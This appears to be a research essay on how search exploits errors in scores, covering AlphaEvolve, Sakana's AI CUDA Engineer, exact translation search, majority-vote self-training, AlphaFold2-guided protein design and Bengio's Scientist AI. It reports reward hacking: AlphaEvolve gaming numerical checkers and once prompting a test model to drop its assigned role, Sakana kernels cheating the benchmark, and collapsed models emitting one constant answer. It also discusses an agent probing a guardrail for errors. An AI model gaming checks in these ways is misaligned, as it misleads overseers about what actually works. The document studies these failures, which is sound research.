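Search can exploit errors in ordinary code as well as in learned scores. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches over computer programs. A language model rewrites programs that have scored well so far, a user-supplied checker runs the new versions and scores their output, and the cycle repeats. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried it on 67 mathematics problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved on the best known result for 23 problems and matched it for 36.

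AlphaEvolve also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In the 2025 blog post *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao, a member of the team, called it "extremely good" at finding such exploits.

The team's first problem asked for a function that maximizes a certain ratio of integrals. The checker estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate to get an impossibly high score. Numerical integration can be exploited this way because it evaluates a function at a limited number of points. For example, a function that equals 1 at those points and 0 almost everywhere else has an estimated average of 1 but a true average near 0. Mathematicians had already proved that the ratio can't exceed 0.411, so impossible scores were easy to recognize. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only bounded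 step functions with equal steps, whose integrals a checker can calculate exactly.

AlphaEvolve also searched for a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. The first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the differences between distances were too small for the checker to detect. After the team changed the score to penalize very short sides, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner has three others at the same distance, but none with four.

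The team built similar protection into other checkers. The "moving sofa" problem asks for the largest shape that can pass around a corner in a corridor. A checker that tests only selected moments of the move could miss a collision that happens between those moments, so the team's checker counted only the parts of the sofa that it could prove stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best known sofa. In a search for cylinders that all touch one another, the team required the contacts to lie within a fixed cube, because the search could otherwise exploit rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders.

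A reader of Tao's post pointed out a logic-puzzle experiment in which AlphaEvolve exploited a language model inside the test. AlphaEvolve wrote the questions for this weaker model to answer, and got a perfect score by telling it to drop its assigned role and answer truthfully.

### Sakana's GPU code

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to search for faster versions of kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. Sakana reported that some were 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported soon afterwards that some of the kernels were bogus because the search had found a way to cheat the evaluation. An outside user exposed this by examining the kernels.

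In a correction quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana admitted that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologized, promised to revise its paper, and made its correctness and timing tests more robust. It said this removed "many" of the loopholes, so others may remain.

Sakana's numbers were surprising but not mathematically impossible, so no one could tell from the score alone whether they came from an exploit. Exploits with believable scores are the hardest to notice, and published cases probably overrepresent the blatant ones. Suppose searches produce 20 absurd results and 100 plausible but false ones, and people catch 90% of the absurd results and 10% of the plausible ones. They would report 18 absurd results and 10 plausible ones, although the plausible kind is five times as common. Case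 reports also don't show how often searches exploit errors, because they seldom record how many searches ran without doing so.

Measuring how often search exploits errors requires a second evaluation hidden from the search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses held-out tasks to test GPU kernels and other algorithms from thousands of runs by three leading models.

### Errors in the guide and errors in the final check

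A guiding score determines which candidates a search develops further, and a final check determines which ones count as successes. In best-of-n, one learned verifier serves as both, so an overrated answer becomes the output. The first polygon checker also served as both, as do program tests that accept wrong code. KataGo's misjudgement of loops is an error in a guiding score. KataGo lost games because of it, and the final check, the rules of Go, still recorded them as losses.

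AlphaEvolve made the same kind of harmless near miss on a problem with an exact final condition. It had to place a certain number of points so that no k of them formed a convex polygon with k corners. The guiding score was the number of such polygons, and only zero counted as success. For every k up to eight, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with just one such polygon. These arrangements scored almost perfectly but did not solve the problem, and the team reported the result as a failure.

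A mathematical argument can sometimes turn an approximate result into an exact one. AlphaEvolve searched for the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping. The score for each arrangement added up the overlaps, and rounding errors often kept this sum slightly above zero. Once the sum was small enough, the team could prove that an exact arrangement existed. The proof raised the best known number from 592 to 593.

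*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) points out that a search with a correct checker can use any method to propose candidates. Tao notes that many of the language model's mistaken suggestions score badly and drop out. They waste computation, but a poor guiding score can still lead the search away from a solution it would otherwise have found.

Formal proof is the strictest final check. For a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction, AlphaEvolve found a construction by testing it on many prime numbers. Google's Deep Think system then wrote a proof, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A mistake by any of the three systems could have stopped the process, but Lean could have accepted an invalid proof only if Lean itself had a bug. In four dimensions, the proof was too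 difficult for AlphaProof, so mathematicians checked it by hand. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes the same two options, confirmation by computer or by an expert.

Even a perfect proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given. Suppose someone translating a problem into Lean accidentally requires a number to be both even and odd. No such number exists, so any conclusion about it follows, and a proof search could find a short, valid proof that is useless for the original problem. To catch the error, someone has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, because the proof is correct and a stricter checker would still accept it.

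## Experiments in which a model is searched against its own score

Some searches have no separate verifier. A translation system can search for the sentence that its own network rates most probable, and a language model can train on whichever answer it gives most often. Protein designers can search for amino acid sequences that a structure-prediction network rates highly. Researchers measure the true score after the search, using human translations, answer keys or laboratory tests.

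### Exact search in machine translation

A neural translation system writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and finishes with an end token. The probability of a translation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Most systems search for the translation with the highest probability, called the mode. They can't compare every possible translation, so they use beam search, with probability as the score.

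Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, replaced beam search with a search that is certain to find the model's most probable translation. The search starts from beam search's answer and explores the alternatives. Because adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, the search can abandon a partial translation once its probability falls below that of the most probable complete translation found so far. When no alternatives remain, that complete translation must be the most probable one overall.

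They tried this on 2,169 English sentences with a system that translates into German. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores how closely the wording matches a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Sentences where search missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (beam of one) | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
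| Beam of ten | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the most probable translation was the end token alone. This happened with almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. Other types of network had the same fault, including a larger, highly tuned system whose most probable translation was empty for 25.8% of sentences. An empty translation is wrong by any standard, so this finding doesn't depend on BLEU, which is a crude measure. Exact search found translations that were more probable under the same network than those from beam search but far worse, which is overoptimization in the strict sense.

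Beam search had hidden the fault by discarding the empty translation early. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) reports that a German-to-English system gave the end token an average probability of about 1 in 12,000 as the first token. A beam of ten drops it immediately if ten other first tokens are more probable. But each further token lowers the probability of the surviving translations, and a good 20-word translation ends up at about 1 in 27,000 on average. The empty translation would be chosen if it were still in the beam. When Shi and colleagues widened the beam to 512, 52.5% of the outputs were empty.

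Stahlberg and Byrne also tested how much of the harm came from length. They could do this for only 48% of the sentences, because they stopped any search that ran for more than a day. On these sentences, exact search scored 27.2 BLEU and beam search with a beam of ten scored 37.0. When they forced exact search to match the length of beam search's translations, it also scored 37.0. Dividing each translation's log probability by its length, a common correction, raised exact search to 36.4. They see the remaining gap as a sign that the correction doesn't fix the underlying model, but the gap is only 0.6 points, so nearly all the harm on these sentences came from short outputs. *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) had already found that a length correction almost eliminates the harm from wide beams.

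### Whether to blame the model or the search for its mode

The training data contained no empty translations, so the network must have learned to overrate them indirectly. Shi and colleagues identified two causes. One is label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network to give wrong tokens a little probability. This makes each token of a good translation slightly less probable, and the effect builds up over a sentence. In their example, a 20-word translation scores higher than the empty one without smoothing but lower with it. Smoothing was the smaller cause, though, since 43% of the outputs were still empty without it.

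The other cause is that sentences of every length finish with the same end token. This token is so common in training that the network gives it some probability even where it never occurs, including at the start. Shi and colleagues trained a system with a different end token for each sentence length, and the share of empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. At a beam size of 512, the outputs were still about a quarter shorter than human translations, so the change did not remove all of the bias toward short outputs.

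Liang, Wang and Cao (2022), in *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding*, corrected trained models' probabilities for the effect of label smoothing. The correction raised BLEU by up to 0.3 with a beam of four and by up to 2.8 with a beam of 200, so the same flaw in the probabilities mattered much more under stronger search.

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that the mode is a poor summary of what a translation model has learned. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from their models. On news text between English and German, these samples covered less than a tenth of the total probability on average, and for over 40% of sentences all 1,000 were different. Empty translations were rare, appearing only about 1.2 times in 1,000 even for sentences where one turned up. The lengths of random samples matched human translations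 fairly well, while beam search's outputs were usually too short.

They suggest using the whole distribution instead, through a rule called minimum Bayes risk. Their version draws 30 random translations and picks the one most similar, on average, to the others. An empty translation can't be picked because it resembles none of the others. On test sets in six translation directions, the rule averaged 28.8 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation, and beam search averaged 28.6. The rule did better than beam search overall for Nepali and Sinhala and worse for German. The comparison favored the rule because the rule also used METEOR to judge similarity.

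Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show in *MAP's not dead yet* that even a perfectly trained model can have a bad mode. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a tiny share of the training examples are junk, which takes only ten forms. Each good abstract is so improbable that a junk output becomes the mode even if only one training example in a trillion is junk. Random sampling from the model would almost never produce the junk.

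Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on language models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions. The mode, or most probable output, was empty for 70.7% of instructions with the basic LLaMA model, which was not trained to follow instructions. It was empty for 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA that had this training. Some non-empty modes were also useless, such as a copy of the prompt. LLaMA's mode was usually a real answer only when the question had a single factual answer. In a translation model and a story-writing model, however, the most probable output of a given length was nearly always fluent if that length was long enough.

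The two replies are compatible. Training choices can make the empty output more or less probable, but when there are very many good answers, even a small error or a little bad data is enough to make a bad output the most probable one. Maximizing probability can therefore select a bad output even when the probabilities are accurate.

Recent translation models still have some of this problem. In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter translation model. Beam search with a beam of five did worse than using a separate quality model to pick the best of ten samples. They then trained the translation model so that its probabilities followed the quality model's scores. The same beam search, still using the translation model's own probabilities, then matched the best of 100 samples. In a human comparison of 200 translations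 into Chinese, the retrained model won 106 times and lost 32.

*Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) compared beam widths of one, three, five and seven across 124 target languages and found that the best width varied widely. It left out wider beams because earlier work had found them ineffective. Neither study therefore tests whether very strong search still ruins the output of recent translation models.

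### Choosing answers by the model's own confidence

In reasoning tasks, a model's confidence in its own solution corresponds to the probability of a translation. Dalal and colleagues ran a beam search that scored partial solutions by the model's own perplexity. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects, and checked the results against known answers. At each step, a beam of width k chose among k² candidates.

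| Model | Change from width 1 to 4, scored by own perplexity | Change from width 1 to 4, scored by a process reward model (PRM) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 0 | +3.4 points |
| Llama | −5.4 points | +6.2 points |
| Mistral | −3.9 points | +8.9 points |

The models and the search were the same in both columns, so the difference in results came from the score. It is less certain that wider beams lowered accuracy. Llama's accuracy had a standard error of 1.3 points at width one and 3.4 at width four, so its 5.4-point drop could be chance. It is safer to conclude that confidence gave the search no useful guidance.

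Dalal and colleagues also derive a limit on how many candidates are useful. They assume that one candidate is right, that it is better than the rest by Δ, and that each score has a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The luckiest of the n − 1 wrong candidates then gains about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$, so search should stop helping once n exceeds

$$1+e^{\Delta^2/2\sigma^2}$$

This gives a limit of two candidates when Δ equals σ and 16 when Δ is 2.33σ. But the model has only one right candidate for any n, so the share of right candidates shrinks as n grows. If the share stayed constant, more candidates would help, as in Joo and Klabjan's model.

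Agreement among samples is usually a better internal score than confidence in a single one. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, and more samples help on some problems but hurt on others. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly 40% of the time. If its wrong answers are all different, a vote over many samples is almost always right. If 45% of its samples give the same wrong answer, the vote is almost always wrong, so it does worse than a single sample. Average accuracy across problems levels off once extra samples stop changing which answers win.

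### Training a model on its own majority vote

A model's majority vote can also serve as the reward in training, so that the model learns to give the answers it already gives most often. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the majority and 0 otherwise. The researchers used known answers only to measure progress, mostly on competition problems outside the training set.

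Accuracy rose at first on all three training sets, peaking at about double its starting level. Later results depended on the problems and on how the researchers made the labels.

| Training problems | Result |
|---|---|
| AIME competition, 1983–2023 (919 problems) | About as good as training on true answers, over ten passes |
| MATH (12,000) | About as good as training on true answers at first, but collapsed when training went beyond two passes |
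| DAPO, harder competition problems (17,398) | Reached about 75% of the result from true answers, peaked at 400–600 steps, then collapsed |
| Easiest third of DAPO | No collapse in three passes |
| Labels fixed in advance from the starting model's votes | Stable, with similar accuracy |
| AIME 2024, training on the test problems themselves (30) | Small gain over the starting model's majority vote, no collapse |

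During the collapse on DAPO, the reward jumped while accuracy fell. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO and stayed stable on MATH.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that, after 846 training steps on science questions, answered 0 to both of the problems shown. Its written reasoning reached the correct result each time, but the model then replaced that result with 0. It received full reward because all its samples agreed.

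Training on the majority vote doesn't have to cause this collapse. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, for a single problem, this reward drives the model towards its most probable answer, whether right or wrong. If each problem behaved separately, accuracy would settle near that of the starting model's majority vote, which is usually better than a single sample. In the collapse, accuracy falls far below that level. This can happen because one network answers all the problems, and giving the same answer to every problem earns full reward without solving any of them.

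The fixed labels support this explanation. A single repeated answer would match few of them, so the shortcut no longer gets a high score. When the vote is updated, training changes both the candidates and the score. A search at inference can exploit errors in a fixed score but can't change the score.

Small sets of problems appear to be safe for another reason. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model soon gives the same answer in all its samples for each problem, so every sample gets the same reward and the model stops learning. In a similar run on AIME 2024, *From the Inside Out* (2026) found that agreement among samples rose much faster than in training on true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

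Rewards based on confidence also fail. One of them, self-certainty, measures how far the model's predictions for each next token are from giving every token an equal chance. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several confidence and agreement rewards, and accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. When it fell depended mainly on the starting model, especially on whether its confident answers tended to be right. As in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, small datasets prevented collapse, even when all the model's initial majority answers were wrong.

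Majority-vote rewards and confidence rewards do different damage. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), models that had collapsed under majority voting on mathematics did about as well as before on other tasks, which suggests that they had learned to insert a wrong final answer but could still reason. Confidence rewards concentrated the model's probability on a few tokens, which affected the other tasks differently. But the nearly random text that Shafayat and colleagues saw shows that majority voting can also destroy reasoning.

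The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems with true answers, and stopping when accuracy on these peaked kept nearly all the gain on other tests. This still requires true answers, though only for a small sample. Newer methods try to do without them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a safeguard that detects when correct answers are disappearing from the votes and intervenes before a wrong majority takes hold, though it notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) uses self-certainty selectively, by comparing solutions with one another, and reports better results than earlier internal rewards.

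### Protein sequences that a structure predictor rates highly

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 network predicts the shape from the amino acid sequence and estimates how accurate its prediction is. Designers can search for sequences whose shape AlphaFold2 predicts with high confidence. AlphaFold2 stays fixed during this search and scores the sequences but doesn't propose them. It was trained to predict structures, not to judge arbitrary designs.

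Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022), in *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, used this method to design proteins in which several identical chains fit together in a ring. Their search started from a random sequence and made random changes, guided by a score that combined AlphaFold2's confidence with the symmetry of the predicted ring. It usually reached a well-defined structure within a few hundred steps.

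Wicky and colleagues selected 150 designs with high AlphaFold2 confidence scores and tried to produce them in bacteria. Almost none yielded a significant amount of soluble protein. A few were slightly soluble, but none of those had both the right number of chains and signs of the intended structure. The researchers suspected that the search had found adversarial sequences, which scored highly under AlphaFold2 but were physically unrealistic.

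Wicky and colleagues then kept the predicted backbones, the path of each chain through space, and replaced the sequences. A second network, ProteinMPNN, proposed 24 to 48 new sequences for each backbone, and AlphaFold2 checked whether these should fold as intended. This time 71 of the 96 designs tested (74%) produced high yields. The median yield was 247 mg per liter of bacterial culture, up from 9 mg. Fifty designs had about the right size, and a more precise measurement confirmed the right number of chains in at least 21. The seven crystal structures they solved all closely matched the designs.

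The backbones from the original search were therefore often good, and the sequences were the main problem. The companion paper, *Robust deep learning based protein sequence design using ProteinMPNN*, describes using the same approach to rescue failed designs. AlphaFold2's confidence could not have separated the original sequences from the ProteinMPNN ones, because both had passed similar thresholds. The difference was that the original search had adjusted each sequence against AlphaFold2 hundreds of times, whereas ProteinMPNN generated its sequences without AlphaFold2, which was then used only to select among a few dozen.

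Checking the original sequences with a second structure predictor could have provided a warning. An updated version of RoseTTAFold made low-confidence predictions for most of them but correctly predicted the structures of almost all the redesigned sequences. This is consistent with the search having exploited errors specific to AlphaFold2.

The experiment shows that a very high score did not bring laboratory success, but not that success rose and then fell as the search continued. Wicky and colleagues did not report producing proteins from earlier stages of the search, and the random starting sequences would probably have failed too. Some designs may also have failed because they were insoluble, which AlphaFold2's confidence was never meant to measure.

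The same kind of search had worked better with an older predictor, trRosetta. *Possibilities of Using De Novo Design for Generating Diverse Functional Food Enzymes*, a review, reports that 62 of 129 designs were soluble and showed the expected structural features. This shows that searching against a structure predictor can produce such proteins without a second network. The two experiments differed in more than the predictor, so comparing them doesn't show that trRosetta was harder to exploit.

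Redesigning the sequence can't help if no real sequence can hold the backbone's shape. *Designing novel solenoid proteins with in silico evolution* used AlphaFold2 to guide a search for solenoids, proteins that wind in a repeating coil. Designs made of flat strands, known as beta-solenoids, failed in the laboratory despite AlphaFold2's high confidence in them, possibly because their backbones had this problem. The search had settled on them in as few as five rounds, much faster than on other solenoids. The paper suggests that this speed, which at first looked promising, may have been a sign that the search was converging on designs that could not work.

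Later design methods include the second network. *AlphaDesign* calls redesign crucial to successful AlphaFold-guided design, and it checks the final sequences with both AlphaFold and another predictor, ESMFold. Even then, high confidence may be a poor guide to which designs will work. In *Stabilizing Plasmodium falciparum proteins for small molecule drug discovery*, researchers used ProteinMPNN to redesign three proteins from a malaria parasite. AlphaFold2 assigned high confidence to every redesign, including the ones that later did poorly in the laboratory.

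## What the cases predict for hypothesis search guided by an internal score

A search can also look for explanations. In hypothesis search, a system proposes explanations of some data, scores each one and relies most on those that score highest. The ideal score is the posterior, the probability of a hypothesis h given the data D and the system's prior beliefs:

$$P(h\mid D)=\frac{P(D\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(D)}$$

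The likelihood P(D|h) is the probability of the data D under hypothesis h, and the prior P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before any data. P(D) is the same for every hypothesis, so a system can rank hypotheses by the product P(D|h)P(h) alone. The base-2 logarithm of this product is a score in bits, and a hypothesis that scores one bit higher than another is twice as probable.

Likelihoods often require too much computation, so a system may estimate them with its own network, which makes the score internal. No published study appears to have measured how accurate such a score remains for the top-ranked hypotheses as the search grows, so any prediction has to be based on the other cases.

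### The Scientist AI proposal

A team led by Yoshua Bengio proposed a system of this kind, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the aim as an AI that understands the world without preferring any particular outcome. Its world model generates theories that explain the data, and its inference machine answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. A theory's prior probability halves with each extra bit needed to write it down, so a theory ten bits longer than another has a prior 1,024 times smaller.

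The world model would build on GFlowNets, networks trained to generate each object with a probability proportional to its score. It would therefore sample theories instead of returning only the best one. But a theory usually leaves many facts unstated, and its exact likelihood is a sum over all the combinations of them. Under the proposal, the inference machine may have to estimate these likelihoods itself, and it trains partly on synthetic data from the world model.

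*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the design further. Its Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. An Explainer proposes intermediate statements relevant to the question, such as the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor also estimates the probability that these are true, and the system averages over several sets of them. The paper is a theoretical argument and reports no experiments.

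*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which describes the design, warns that optimizing against an overconfident model can turn up "false treasures" that exist only in the model. To prevent this, it proposes spreading belief over all plausible theories. This would work with the exact posterior, but the system would have only a learned approximation.

### Search inside trained networks

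Scientist AI would write its hypotheses in words, mathematics or code. A network can also learn to search within its own activations, where developers can't easily see the candidates or the score. Researchers have found signs of such internal search in game-playing networks.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the policy network of the chess engine Leela without its tree search. In positions with a single best line, a small model could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. The activations on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines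 of play, although this varies a lot between positions.

Researchers have gone further with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) found an internal plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) then showed that the network makes this plan by extending paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and cutting back those that hit obstacles. Where paths conflict, the one with the strongest activation suppresses the others. Clearing the stored activity in 37 of the channels that hold these paths cut the solve rate by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other channels.

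These activations resemble a value function, but they don't match the training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 points for each step, yet the activations don't record a path's length. The network usually chooses the shorter path, but only because that path connects a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network take the longer of two paths. A learned internal score can therefore differ from the true score. The difference did little harm here, and extra thinking time raised the network's solve rate by 4.7%.

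Even a sound internal search may not determine the output. In the chess puzzles from *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, look-ahead worked normally, but Leela's late layers overrode its result with a bias toward safe play. Steering the network against that bias recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

There is less evidence from language models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested whether Qwen-3 models choose "an" over "a" because they are about to write "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose the article this way, and switching off its features for the planned word made it worse at choosing correctly. When the models completed rhyming couplets, even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) suggests that many models contain information about future words without using it to plan. In theory, a deeper network can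 search further. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer with k layers that looks $1+2^{k-3}$ steps ahead in a graph, or 33 steps with eight layers.

All these networks search over moves, words or paths. Nobody has shown that a network internally proposes explanations of data and ranks them by an estimated posterior. The predictions below are therefore about explicit hypothesis search, and would apply to hypothesis search inside a network only if it exists.

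### How the cases compare

| Case | Who optimizes | Candidates tried | Prunes partial candidates? | Do similar candidates share errors? | Does the truth correct the score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Go engines | A trained opponent | Up to 10 million positions per move, by the engine | No, but it neglects low-rated moves | Yes, positions with loops | When search reaches the capture, or in retraining |
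| Best-of-n | The system | Up to 60,000 answers | No | Depends on the verifier | Not during the search |
| Beam search with a process reward model | The system | Up to 256 at each step | Yes | Probably | Not during the search |
| Exact search in translation | The system | All, in effect | Only those that can't win | Yes, very short outputs | No |
| Training on a majority vote | The training process | 32 answers per problem, for hundreds of steps | No | Yes, one answer for every problem | No |
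| Protein design with AlphaFold2 | The system | Hundreds of changes per sequence | No | Unknown | Only in the laboratory, afterwards |
| Hypothesis search in Scientist AI | The system | Not specified | Possibly | Probably, because related explanations share statements | In a later training run |

Exact search in translation is the closest match to hypothesis search guided by an internal score, because the system looks for the translation it rates most probable, with no opponent and no correction. The Go attacks are the least similar case, but they provide the best evidence that a single error can affect a whole family of candidates.

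Even with an exact score, the top-ranked hypothesis can be misleading. In translation, one bad output could outrank many good ones. Similarly, if a correct theory has a million detailed versions, each with a millionth of its probability, a crude rival with only one version could rank first while being far less probable than the correct theory as a whole. Grouping versions of the same theory and ranking the groups by their total probability would avoid this.

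### Predictions and their support

The safest prediction is that good average calibration will not ensure that the top-ranked hypotheses are as reliable as their scores imply. A score is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the statements it rates at 90% are true. If this held at every score for the hypotheses a search proposes, the highest-scoring of many independent proposals would be as reliable as its score implied. But developers usually measure calibration on ordinary queries, few of which score near the top.

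Bengio and colleagues' accuracy argument has the same gap. They define a failure as a query to which the Predictor assigns a probability near 1 when the posterior probability is lower, such as above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. They prove that failures become rare with enough training, provided that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the queries it receives in use, but they acknowledge that some overconfident answers may remain. Suppose one proposal in 1,000 is such a failure. A search that scores 1,000 independent proposals then has a 63% chance of including at least one, and the failure's high score puts it near the top of the ranking. The guarantee would protect the top-ranked hypotheses only if it held for the queries that the search selects.

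The gap between the internal score and the exact posterior should also widen as the search considers more hypotheses. This prediction is fairly well supported, because selection favors overestimates and Gao and colleagues measured such a gap for best-of-n. The selected hypotheses may also eventually get worse, but this is less certain. It depends on whether the largest overestimates belong to bad hypotheses, and Lightman and colleagues saw no overall decline with their process reward model.

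*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that more computing power will reliably make Scientist AI more accurate. The argument is about compute spent training the networks to match the posterior, but compute spent searching against a trained network can have the opposite effect. Gao and colleagues saw both effects, as more sampling caused a decline and larger reward models delayed it.

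Longer explanations should have larger errors in their estimated probabilities. The probability of an explanation with several statements is the product of each statement's probability given the earlier ones. If every factor is 5% too high, the estimate for a 20-statement explanation is 2.7 times the correct value, an error of 1.4 bits. In a randomly chosen explanation, overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, but search favors explanations with more overestimates. Pruning can also discard the true explanation early. The evidence for this prediction is moderate because most of it comes from small mathematics models. Deeper search also helped KataGo once it reached positions that its value head judged correctly. Lengthening an explanation doesn't correct errors in this way unless the system can compute the explanation's likelihood exactly.

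Search should exploit a scorer's errors more when the data are unfamiliar, although how much more is hard to predict. Leaving the hardest problems out of training hurt Yu and colleagues' value model much more than their process reward model. The risk is especially high in scientific discovery, because a new theory may be unlike any in the scorer's training data.

Underrating a right answer could matter more here than in best-of-n, where other right answers were usually available, because data may have only one true explanation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* predicts that the system will underestimate the likelihood of theories that are costly to compute with. The paper presents this partly as an advantage, since the bias favors theories that are practical to use. But the system could also reject a true theory because its consequences are hard to calculate.

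Finally, search should exploit a fixed score more easily than one corrected with outside evidence. Human labels on high-scoring wrong answers probably helped Lightman and colleagues' process reward model, and retraining protected Go engines against known attacks. Updating a score from the system's own outputs doesn't add outside evidence. Training on majority-vote labels was stable when the labels stayed fixed but could collapse when the model kept updating them.

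Scientist AI could contain a similar loop, because the inference machine's likelihood estimates affect which theories the world model generates, and those theories supply training data for the inference machine. An error could therefore reinforce itself. Collapse is not a firm prediction, though, because real data also constrain the theories, and the majority vote had no such constraint. Bengio and colleagues also keep new observations out of a training run so that the Predictor can't learn to influence events. As a result, errors that those observations would expose remain until the next run.

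### A rare error that displaces the true hypothesis

Suppose the true hypothesis, T, scores −100 bits. A false hypothesis, F, should score −120, which would make it about a million times less probable than T. But the network overestimates F's likelihood by 25 bits and scores it −95, so F looks 32 times more probable than T. The network scores T and all other hypotheses correctly, and the others all score below T. Each proposal has a 2% chance of being T and a 0.01% chance of being F.

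If the system returns the highest-scoring of n proposals, it returns T when T is among them and F is not. The chance of this is $0.9999^n-0.9799^n$.

| Proposals scored (n) | System returns T | System returns F |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 86% | 1% |
| 300 | 97% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

In this invented example, the score's average error is only 0.0025 bits per proposal. A test on 1,000 random proposals would miss F about 90% of the time, but a search over 50,000 would almost certainly find it.

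### The case against the analogy

Hypothesis search has no opponent trying to cause errors. This is a good reason to discount the Go win rates, because the attackers trained for thousands of GPU-days to lead the other player into mistakes. It is a weaker reason to discount the translation and protein results, where searches found bad outputs without an opponent.

It also fails for one intended use of Scientist AI, as a guardrail that blocks another AI's actions when they seem too likely to cause harm. An agent that keeps proposing actions until one passes is in effect searching for the guardrail's errors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. Bengio and colleagues leave adversarial queries out of their safety argument.

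That argument depends partly on how errors are distributed. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which serious harm requires 10,000 separate misjudgments by the guardrail. If 1% of possible Predictors made each mistake, independently of the others, the share making all of them would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. They say this figure is only illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. The Go results are a reason for caution, because the engines' errors were far from independent.

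Another reply is that a system can sometimes recompute a likelihood exactly. If a hypothesis is a program that gives a probability for each observation, a computer can run it and multiply the probabilities. Checking F would expose the 25-bit error, and T would move to the top. The system would need to check only its leading hypotheses. *AI and World Models* (2026) makes a related argument that networks can propose proofs and Bayesian inferences because other methods can verify them reliably. The AlphaEvolve case supports this reply, since checkers that calculated integrals exactly would have ruled out its false solutions.

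Exactly checking a theory with 50 unobserved yes-or-no facts can require a sum over about $10^{15}$ combinations, although some theories have a structure that makes the sum easier. Checking only the hypotheses that the network scores highest also misses a true hypothesis if the network scores it too low to be included.

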